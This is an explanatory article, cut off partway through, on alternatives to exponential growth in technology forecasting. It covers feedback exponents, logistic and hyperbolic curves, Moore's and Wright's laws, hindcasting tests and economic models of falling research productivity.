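# Alternatives to exponential growth in technology forecasting

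## The main growth curves and the equation that links them

Technology forecasters estimate how capable, cheap or widespread a technology will become. They often do this by extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel, and extending it. For a rising quantity, they usually choose exponential growth, in which the quantity increases by the same percentage every year.

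Exponential growth assumes that a trend rises by the same percentage each year. A trend may instead keep rising forever but by a smaller percentage each year, level off at a maximum, or peak and then decline. The percentage may also increase, in the extreme case so fast that the equation reaches infinity on a date the forecaster can calculate. These curves can be nearly identical over a few years but differ by factors of millions over a century. Most of them come from a single equation with one adjustable number, which readers can follow with school algebra.

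### Growth rate, doubling time and the word "exponential"

Let A be the size of whatever the forecaster is tracking. The forecaster can measure its growth as the absolute increase per year, dA/dt, or as the growth rate, g, which is that increase divided by A. If a factory makes 100 batteries a day and raises its daily output by 7 over a year, its growth rate is 7% a year. If it starts at 200 a day and raises its daily output by the same 7 over a year, its growth rate is 3.5%.

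Exponential growth has a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double. In years, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate, or about ten years at 7% and 70 years at 1%. This rule works only for exponential growth. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, points out that it is a mistake to describe any other kind of growth by a single doubling time, because the doubling time changes as the quantity grows. Saying that a technology always "doubles every two years" therefore assumes that its growth is exponential.

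In ordinary speech, "exponential" has a looser meaning. Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* collects complaints from mathematicians about phrases like "exponentially more difficult" and answers that dictionaries record how people use words, and that people use "exponential" for any extremely rapid increase. That is a fair defence for a dictionary, but the loose sense is no use to a forecaster because it confuses the speed of growth with its shape. The mathematician John D. Cook illustrates the difference with two fortunes. Someone who earns a million dollars a day gets rich quickly, but the growth is linear because every day adds the same amount. A deposit of $100 at 3% compound interest grows exponentially but slowly. (The interest would take about 630 years to reach a million dollars a day.) The University of Maryland teaching page *"Exponential" is not always "fast"* (2007)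 makes the same point with an account that pays 1%.

### Feedback and the exponent r

Whether the growth rate holds steady depends on feedback, the effect of present size on further growth. Bacteria make more bacteria, and engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. The simplest equation that lets the strength of this effect vary is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the feedback exponent. Doubling A multiplies the yearly increase by 2^r, which is 1.41 for r = 1/2, 2 for r = 1, and 4 for r = 2. With r = 0, the increase stays the same however large A becomes, so there is no feedback. With a negative r, the increase shrinks as A grows, so each year adds less than the year before.

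Chemistry offers unusually clear examples because the exponent follows from how molecules copy themselves. *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017) describes three cases. If each molecule can copy itself alone, it does so at the same rate regardless of the others, so total output is proportional to the number of molecules and r = 1. If two molecules must meet to make a third, the number of possible meetings rises with the square of the population, and r = 2. If new copies tend to stick to their originals, most molecules are inactive because they are bound in pairs. The number of free molecules then rises only as the square root of the total, so r = 1/2.

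*The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) reports that the first chemical system to copy itself, found in 1986, followed a square-root growth law that chemists had not seen before. The system built a piece of DNA six bases long from two pieces of three bases each. The paper also cites a 1938 remark by the mathematician Vito Volterra that males and females of a sexually reproducing species have to find each other, which suggests r = 2 rather than the r = 1 that population biologists would normally assume.

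The same equation appears with different symbols in several fields. Epidemiologists fit it to the early weeks of outbreaks. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* uses an exponent between 0 and 1 to measure how far an epidemic falls short of exponential spread. Economists use the equation to model the growth of knowledge. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI systems that help build better ones.

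Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry wanted central banks to consider replacing compound interest with growth that follows dx/dt = kxʳ, with r below 1. In their calculations, with k = 5% a year and r = 0.95, a deposit of €1 grows 87-fold in a century, while a deposit of €1 billion grows only 5.5-fold. Under ordinary compounding, where r = 1, both would grow 148-fold. The constant k is the growth rate only when r is exactly 1. For any other exponent, the growth rate depends on size, and the value of k depends on the unit, such as euros or cents. It is therefore safer to describe a curve by r and its initial growth rate, g₀, which a forecaster can estimate directly from the data.

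### How the growth rate changes

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate at any size:

g = kA^(r − 1)

The next step needs only a fact about percentages. When A rises by 1%, A² rises by about 2%, the square root of A rises by about half a per cent, and 1/A falls by about 1%. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its percentage change by that power. So while A grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself changes at the percentage rate (r − 1)g. To turn that percentage into an absolute change, multiply it by g:

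dg/dt = (r − 1)g²

If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r equals 1, it stays constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises, and it rises faster the higher it gets.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, define "regular growth" by this rule, for exponents up to 1. They object that economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. They are right mathematically, because when r is below 1 the growth rate falls towards zero but the quantity still eventually passes every finite level. This pattern is called sub-exponential growth.

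The rule is easier to picture through the reciprocal, 1/g. This is the number of years that a quantity would need to add its own present size if the absolute increase stayed as it is today. At a growth rate of 7% it is 14.3 years. From the rule for g it follows that 1/g changes by a fixed amount each year:

1/g = 1/g₀ + (1 − r)t

With r = 0 this waiting time gets one year longer every year. With r = 1/2 it gets half a year longer, and with r = 1 it does not change. With r = 2 it gets one year shorter every year, so a wait of 14.3 years at the start has shrunk to nothing 14.3 years later, and at that moment the growth rate is infinite. For any exponent above 1 the wait runs out at

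t* = 1/((r − 1)g₀)

Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (Grosjean and Huillet, 2016) derives the same date in terms of k and the starting size.

To get the size itself, put g = kA^(r − 1) back into the line for 1/g and solve for A. With A₀ for the starting size, the result is

A(t) = A₀[1 + (1 − r)g₀t]^(1/(1 − r))

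Setting r = 0 gives a straight line, A₀(1 + g₀t). Setting r = 1/2 gives a quadratic, A₀(1 + g₀t/2)². Setting r = 2 gives A₀/(1 − g₀t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity as g₀t approaches 1. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as r approaches 1 the curve tends to the exponential A₀e^(g₀t). Growth with r above 1 is hyperbolic, meaning that size varies as an inverse power of the time left until t*. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, a class of curves that eventually overtake every exponential. Ord shows that some curves in this class do not reach infinity at any finite date.

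Grosjean and Huillet also show that every curve in the family is an exponential running on a clock whose speed varies as A^(r − 1). As the quantity grows, the clock slows down if r is below 1 and speeds up if r is above 1. They call the change of behaviour at r = 1 "quite sharp". It is sharp in the very long run, because a curve with an exponent of 1.01 reaches infinity in a finite time and one with an exponent of 0.99 does not, but it is gentle within the span of an ordinary forecast. Three curves that start at size 1 with an initial growth rate of 7% a year and exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 reach 2.55, 2.66 and 2.80 after 14 years. After 140 years they reach 926, about 18,000 and about 100 quadrillion.

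### What an infinite answer means

Nobody who works with these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, but modellers disagree about what a singularity in an equation implies. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, on deaths from COVID-19, rules out exponents above 1 on the grounds that a singularity is mathematically unacceptable. Groth and colleagues would allow such exponents only to describe temporary phases. Ord is more tolerant, arguing that a hyperbola may fit a real process well for a while, better than an equally simple exponential, and then stop fitting before t* because of some effect the model left out. The period of good fit may be short and still cover an enormous range of sizes, because so much of a hyperbola's rise comes at the end.

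Ord's argument is stronger, at least for forecasting. Exponential growth also leads to absurd results if it continues long enough. In McMaster University's course notes *Growth & Sigmoids*, a yogurt culture that grew without limit would be the size of the Earth after four days, yet biologists still use exponential growth to model the first few hours. A forecaster can conclude from a singularity that the model must fail before a certain date, but needs data to determine whether it has already failed.

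### The logistic curve

No value of r in dA/dt = kA^r ever brings growth to a halt. For that the equation needs another term. The simplest choice is to take exponential growth and subtract something that starts out negligible and ends by cancelling it. Ord gives the equation in this form:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The new letter K is the ceiling, the level that the quantity approaches and does not pass. Ecologists call it the carrying capacity. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

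g = k(1 − A/K)

When A is tiny the growth rate is close to k, and the curve is very nearly exponential. As A increases the growth rate falls in a straight line, and it would reach zero at A = K. The result is a symmetric S shape, the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations. Its solution is

A(t) = K/[1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)]

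The S-curve's inflection point, where the absolute yearly increase stops rising and starts to fall, comes at exactly half the ceiling, because the yearly increase is proportional to A(K − A) and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. A forecaster who waits for the yearly increase to shrink before suspecting a ceiling will not suspect one until the technology is halfway there. The percentage growth rate gives a much earlier sign, since it falls from the beginning.

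Upkeep can also put a ceiling on growth. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, assume that a city's resources vary as a power of its population, and that the city uses part of them to maintain its inhabitants. If the exponent is below 1, upkeep catches up with resources and the population follows an S-curve. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, a city large enough to cover its upkeep at the start grows to infinity in a finite time. The equation is the feedback equation with an upkeep term subtracted. For exponents below 1, this term creates a ceiling on growth that would otherwise slow forever without stopping.

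### Five curves from the same starting point

The table compares five curves that all start at size 1 with a growth rate of 7% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 4. The rate compounds continuously, so the exponential reaches 2.01 in ten years, compared with 1.97 if it compounded once a year.

| Curve | r | Size after 10 years | Size after 14 years | Size after 30 years | Growth rate at 14 years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes |
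|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 3.10 | 3.5% | 14.3 years | 28.6 years |
| Quadratic | 1/2 | 1.82 | 2.22 | 4.20 | 4.7% | 11.8 years | 16.7 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 4 | none | 1.84 | 2.21 | 3.38 | 4.2% | 11.8 years | never complete |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 8.17 | 7% | 9.9 years | 9.9 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 3.33 | 50 | infinite at 14.3 years | 350% | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |

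The curves stay close together for most of the first decade. After five years the linear curve is at 1.35 and the hyperbola at 1.54. The hyperbola then rises much faster. It takes 14 years to go from 1 to 50, and goes from 50 to infinity in the next three and a half months.

The doubling times show how a curve can reach infinity by a fixed date. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's formula for the doubling time implies that each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. That factor is 2 for the linear curve, 1.41 for the quadratic, and one half for the hyperbola with r = 2. The hyperbola's successive doublings therefore take 7.1 years, 3.6 years, 1.8 years and so on, and the infinite series of doublings takes 14.3 years in total.

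The quadratic and logistic curves stay within 1% of each other for the first 14 years, even though the quadratic grows without limit and the logistic can never exceed 4. By year 30 the quadratic has reached 4.20 and the logistic 3.38. By year 50 they have reached 7.56 and 3.89.

### Plots that straighten each curve

Each of these curves becomes a straight line when the data are plotted in a suitable way. This is useful because people are poor at telling rising curves apart by eye but fairly good at judging whether a line is straight.

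| Curve | What to plot | What the line gives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A against time, on ordinary axes | The slope is the yearly increase |
| Quadratic, and other powers of time | log A against log time (log-log axes) | The slope is the power, 1/(1 − r), so 2 for a quadratic |
| Exponential | log A against time (a log scale) | The slope is the growth rate, with natural logarithms |
| Hyperbolic, r = 2 | 1/A against time | The line falls and reaches zero at t* |
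| Logistic | log(A/(K − A)) against time | The slope is k, with natural logarithms |

Forecasters most often use a log scale, on which a line curves downwards when the growth rate is falling and upwards when it is rising. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* uses the downward curve to recognise sub-exponential epidemics. A downward curve does not show whether growth has a ceiling, because the logistic curve, which has one, bends downwards, and so do the quadratic and linear curves, which don't.

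The directions are reversed on the reciprocal plot. Nielsen, who uses it on world population estimates, warns that a turn to slower growth appears as an upward bend. The plot is also specific to r = 2. For any other exponent above 1, the quantity to plot is A^(1 − r), or 1/√A when r = 1.5.

Log-log axes and the logistic plot both require a number that the data may not contain. A power of time is straight on log-log axes only if the forecaster counts time from the date when the curve would have been at zero. Groth and colleagues' formula puts that date 1/((1 − r)g₀) years before the start of the record, which is 28.6 years for the quadratic in the table. Counting from the first data point instead produces a bend that is not in the trend. The logistic plot requires the ceiling, K, which forecasters are usually still trying to find while growth is under way. They can try different values of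 K until the points line up, but the resulting line is weaker evidence for a logistic curve than a straight line on a log scale is for an exponential, because the log scale has nothing to adjust.

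## The case for a constant growth rate

A straight line on a log scale has only two parameters, a starting size and a growth rate, and a forecaster can estimate both from a short record. Many technologies have stayed close to such a line for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year on average. A steady percentage fall in cost counts as a constant growth rate because the amount a dollar buys grows exponentially.

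### Improvement in proportion to what exists

In the feedback equation, a constant growth rate means r = 1. Technology could behave this way if inventors make new designs mainly out of old ones, because each success then adds to the material for the next. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates invention as the transfer and combination of existing ideas, and obtains exponential improvement. The paper argues that a technology's rate of improvement depends at least partly on its engineering, such as how much changing one component disturbs the others. It also treats the amount of effort in a field as unimportant to the rate. If that is right, each technology has a fairly fixed growth rate, which past data should reveal.

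Individual technologies do level off, however. Rieber and a co-author report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Designers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, and both transistors per chip and computations per dollar kept growing exponentially. Defenders of the exponential explain this as a series of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the most ambitious version of this argument, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traces a single exponential from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the merging of human and artificial intelligence.

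The relay is easier to check on chips. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) counted the transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Density rose in six waves. In a typical wave it grew about tenfold in six years and then barely moved for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years averages out to a doubling every 33 months, the same doubling time they found when they fitted a plain exponential to the data from 1973 onward.

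Burg and Ausubel themselves take the waves as evidence against an exponential process. Their wave model fits better even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the doubling time before 1973 was only 17 months, and miniaturisation has slowed since 2000. They also note that each wave required exponentially growing investment in research. The waves matter for forecasting next year's chip, but the average pace may be enough for a forecast 20 years out, provided new waves keep arriving.

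In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) prove a theorem that makes that condition precise. They multiply N logistic curves of equal steepness whose inflection points come at regular intervals. Each curve adds 1 to the product's growth rate well before its inflection point and almost nothing well after it. The growth rate therefore starts near N and falls by about 1 as each curve passes its inflection point, until the last one levels off and growth stops. So a fixed set of technologies produces a slowing trend, however well their S-curves are staggered. To hold the growth rate constant, inventors have to keep starting new S-curves at a steady pace, and each new curve has to multiply performance by about as much as the last.

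Growth sometimes resumes after appearing to level off. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a 1995 study of the machines that print circuits with light, whose performance had seemed to flatten before it improved again. In other cases, the next technology's growth curve starts late and progress slows. Makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years for two decades. From 1998 they doubled it only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it once.

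### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers have since stretched the name "Moore's law" to cover any technology whose unit cost C falls exponentially with time:

C = C₀e^(−μt)

Wright's law is older and makes cost depend on production. In a 1936 study of aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed that each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. Writing X for cumulative production and w for the strength of the effect:

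C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−w)

The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate g, so that X = X₀e^(gt). Then

C = C₀(e^(gt))^(−w) = C₀e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with μ = wg. Sahal pointed out the equivalence in 1979, and it holds well in practice. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38, meaning each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. Cumulative production grew at 31.8% a year, compounded continuously. Multiplying the two gives a price fall of 12.1% a year, the same rate as the price record gives on its own.

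The laws still imply different causes. Under Wright's law, a government that pays for extra solar panels makes later panels cheaper, while under Moore's law, panels get cheaper over time whether or not it buys any. Price records can't show which law has the cause right while production grows smoothly, and cumulative production is even smoother, because adding up the years evens out the good and bad ones. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

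The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters most when production stops growing exponentially. If a factory's yearly output levels off, cumulative production grows linearly. The amount a dollar buys then grows only as a power of time under Wright's law, which is slower than exponential, while under Moore's law it keeps growing exponentially at the same rate.

### Testing the laws on old data

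Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested each law by hindcasting, which meant fitting it to the data before a given year and scoring its forecasts against what happened next. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested Goddard's law (in which cost depends on the current year's output), a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two hybrids.

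Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well, though slightly worse at long range. The differences between laws were small. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A hybrid of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but gave such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the statistical comparison.

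The failed hybrid is a good argument for the exponential as a default. A record of 10 or 20 points is too short to estimate many parameters reliably, and a ceiling or a feedback exponent adds another parameter that could be wrong. But none of the six laws had a ceiling or a finite-time singularity, so it is unclear whether a logistic curve or a hyperbola would have done better. This gap matters because S-curves were the most common shape among the growth-curve studies covered by a later review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

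Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year leaves no trace, because the model expects next year's cost to return to the line. They used a random walk with drift instead, in which y, the natural logarithm of cost, moves like this:

y(t) = y(t − 1) − μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm falls by a steady amount μ, the drift, and also takes a random shock n. The shocks accumulate, so a shortage that raises this year's price raises the whole expected path after it. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change over the last m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

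σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. When m is 5, the typical error is about 1.1σ one year ahead, 3.2σ at five years and 10σ at twenty. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the growth rate outweighs all the shocks to come.

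Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of cost data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. To close the gap, they let part of each shock carry over into the following year. They set the carry-over at 0.63 to match the errors, although averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 0.25. The width of their error bands therefore depends on a number they fitted to the same data.

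Their most direct evidence for a constant growth rate comes from varying m, the length of the record used to make each forecast. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they report, and by roughly the amount the model implies. If growth rates varied a great deal over the decades, adding older data would eventually make forecasts worse.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil and nuclear power. They made that choice using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Second, at horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Falling growth rates would produce that pattern, though few of the records are long enough to test for them properly.

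Later work has mostly extended these tests. Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise on 51 technologies, nearly all from the same collection. Even when they supplied the true future production figures, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the laws to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Technological knowledge rose with time, consistent with Moore's law, but the estimates for Wright's law suggested that slow learning held progress back, so patterns in the cost of a single technology, such as the transistor, may not apply to a whole country's knowledge.

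### The knife-edge objection

Exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1, and nothing obvious keeps it there. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives an example in which technology and capital produce output, output adds to capital, and capital supports research. Growth is exponential only if α + λ/β = 1, where α measures how strongly capital raises output and λ/β measures the returns to research. If α is 0.3, λ/β has to be 0.7. At 0.69 output grows as a power of time, and at 0.71 it reaches infinity at a finite date. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) objects that exponential models typically need knowledge to spill over between people to one exact degree, which micro-level observations do not support.

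The argument from combining ideas has the same weakness. If inventors could try every pair of ideas, r would be 2, as it is for molecules that must meet in pairs. It would be 1 only if the number of combinations they try grows in proportion to the number of ideas.

Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, replies that any regular growth pattern needs at least one such assumption. The logistic curve, for example, has an exponent of exactly 1 built in, because its equation begins with kA. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the logistic, but it gives no positive reason to believe that r is 1. Ord argues that r = 1 looks so unlikely only because economists first assume that growth follows a power of A and then imagine drawing the power at random.

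For a forecaster, a better reply than either is that an exponent near 1 is good enough over 14 years. At an initial growth rate of 7%, curves with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are only about 10% apart by then, while Farmer and Lafond put the typical yearly shock to solar module prices at about 15%. Over a century the gap is too large, and the objection stands.

### Trends that bend upwards

Long data series give more concrete evidence against a constant growth rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, some of them per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking performances and fitted the family of curves that the feedback equation produces, with r free to vary. In all six cases r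 was significantly above 1, the value for a plain exponential, which means that doubling times had been shrinking.

The best reply is in the same paper, where two exponentials joined at a break, with a faster rate after it, scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The margins were too small to decide between the two models. So the growth rate may have been constant for long periods and increased once. The economist William Nordhaus concluded this about computer speed, and found the break around the Second World War.

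Nagy and colleagues distrust this reading because allowing two trends leaves no grounds for ruling out a third. They are right, and under this defence the growth rate is constant only between breaks whose timing nobody can predict. Farmer and Lafond accept a similar limit, suggesting that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

Upward bends may not be limited to computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a super-exponential trend in small arms over 800 years. That evidence is weaker, because the study worked out its measure of performance and the growth curve together. A simpler measure, the projectile's kinetic energy, followed no such trend.

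### Doubling times and error bands

While the growth rate stays constant, the doubling time does too, and the next ten years should bring the same multiple as the last ten. This makes some questions easy to answer. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor to solar modules that was a third of their price in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If solar prices fall 10% a year, solar needs 11 years to catch up, whatever the two starting prices are in dollars.

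The uncertainty in a forecast grows along with the total change it projects. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a median module price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95% band from roughly 2 cents to $1.20, and a 5% chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013. In a 2013 paper using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range falls by only one cent over the decade even though the central estimate falls by two-thirds.

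## The case for growth slower than exponential

A quantity whose growth rate falls towards zero may level off or grow without limit, depending on how quickly the rate falls. If a quantity starts growing at 7% a year and the rate falls smoothly, halving every decade, it will never reach three times its starting size, because the later percentages are too small to add up to much. If the rate instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value after equal intervals, the quantity will grow without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit.

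The rule that Groth and colleagues call regular growth produces the endless kind. They write it as

dg/dt = −βg²

and call β the damping coefficient. It equals 1 − r, so it measures how far the feedback falls short of what exponential growth needs.

| Damping coefficient β | Exponent r | Kind of growth | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Exponential | as long as the last |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | The yearly increase keeps rising, but the growth rate falls | up to twice as long as the last |
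| 1 | 0 | Linear | twice as long as the last |
| Above 1 | Below 0 | The yearly increase shrinks but never reaches zero | more than twice as long as the last |
| Infinite | none | Stagnation | for ever |

Groth and colleagues fitted the rule to income per person in a sample of OECD countries after the Second World War. The estimates of β ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany, where the fitted growth rate in 1951 was 12.4%. The reciprocal of Germany's growth rate starts at 1/0.124, or 8.06 years, and rises by 1.43 years every year. After 50 years the reciprocal is 79.6 years, so the growth rate is 1.3%. By then income per person has grown 5.0-fold, while a constant 12.4% would have multiplied it almost 500-fold. The first doubling takes 9.6 years, the second 26 and the third 69.

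The fit was very good, but Germany in 1951 was rebuilding after the war, and its growth would have slowed anyway as it caught up with its neighbours. Groth and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their rule describes the data better than a gradual return to steady exponential growth.

### A fixed number of researchers

A reason to expect r below 1 in technology comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) proposed an equation for how researchers add to the stock of ideas:

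dA/dt = γS^λA^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by productivity. S is the number of researchers, and γ sets the pace. The two exponents represent the two drags on growth. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate at which they produce new ideas. If λ is 1/2, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises that rate by only 41%.

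The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing ideas help, but not enough for a constant number of researchers to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. If φ is below 0, existing ideas make new ones harder to find on balance, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Groth and colleagues use economists' nicknames for these cases, "standing on the shoulders" and "fishing out".

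If the number of researchers is fixed, γS^λ is a constant, k, and Jones's equation becomes the feedback equation with r = φ. If φ is below 1, the stock of ideas therefore grows in the long run as time raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Duplication affects the pace of growth but doesn't change this power. The stock grows as the square of time if φ is 1/2, in a straight line if φ is 0, and as the square root of time if φ is −1.

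Exponential growth is still possible if the number of researchers itself grows exponentially, at a rate n. The growth rate of ideas is γS^λA^(φ − 1), which stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^(1 − φ). That requires λn = (1 − φ)g, or

g = λn/(1 − φ)

With λ at 1/2 and φ at 0, a research workforce growing by 4% a year keeps ideas growing by 2% a year. The workforce can't grow for ever while people do the research, since population has limits. (If AI systems do it, S may grow along with A, which changes the exponent.)

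Groth and colleagues found that growth in Jones's model can continue after population levels off, though economists have often concluded that it would stop. The outcome depends on how much a society values the future. If it gives future generations the same weight as the present one, it keeps a constant share of its workers in research, and growth continues as a power of time. If it discounts the future at a constant rate, however small, it gradually moves everyone from research into production because the return on research keeps falling, and growth stops. When people learn by producing things, as in Wright's law, the learning continues even in a society that discounts the future, because nobody has to give up present output for it.

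### Falling research productivity

The most influential measurements of these drags are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. The paper starts from the accounting identity that growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To count researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This puts laboratory equipment and salaries into one unit and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

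The best-known example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in the study.

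Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half. Research productivity, the ratio of growth to effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that, at this rate, effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Figures for the whole economy don't establish whether research productivity has fallen, because an economy with more researchers may also have more products for them to work on. If the number of researchers per product stayed the same, each product could improve at a steady rate with no fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single products, and the results for chips and crops are strong evidence against this explanation.

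Duplication does not fully explain the fall either. If λ is 1/2, an 18-fold rise in research effort is equivalent to only a 4.2-fold rise, so the productivity of chip research would still have fallen by a factor of 4.2.

The estimated fall in research productivity for chips depends on which firms' research one counts. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives a factor of 8, and a broader count gives 26. For Intel alone, the factor is 347. The blog Nintil suggests that some companies, Intel above all, may have got worse at research. That may be true of Intel, but its research spending was bound to grow greatly because it was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. The fall also isn't confined to Intel, since even the lowest industry-wide estimate is eightfold.

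A more basic objection is to measuring ideas by percentage gains. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls exponential growth an odd baseline. It estimates that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is not surprising that this doubling takes more people than the first.

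The objection is right about the word "harder", but the forecasting problem remains. In Jones's equation, φ measures the difficulty without requiring a choice of baseline. Taking λ as 1, the chip figures give 1 − φ = 6.8/35, so φ is about 0.8. This means old ideas helped chip designers a great deal, but not quite enough to sustain exponential growth with a constant number of researchers. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, chip density would have grown roughly as the fifth power of time, rising about 14-fold over the next ten years, compared with 33-fold at a constant 35%.

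The economy as a whole looks far worse. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while overall productivity grew by about 1.45% a year, which puts φ at roughly −2.5. The figure is rough because the two rates cover slightly different periods and productivity depends on much besides research.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that growth has slowed for reasons outside research. They followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth also held fairly steady, but the growth not explained by patents declined. If they are right, Jones's φ reflects both the difficulty of finding ideas and whatever else is slowing firms down, and hiring more researchers looks like a more promising policy than Bloom and colleagues' figures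 suggest. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because a patent can cover a large advance or a trivial one.

### Productivity that rises by constant amounts

Researchers can also look for sub-exponential growth in productivity itself, without counting research at all. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, did this with total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In his calculations, output Y depends on productivity A, capital K and hours of work L:

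Y = AK^αL^(1 − α)

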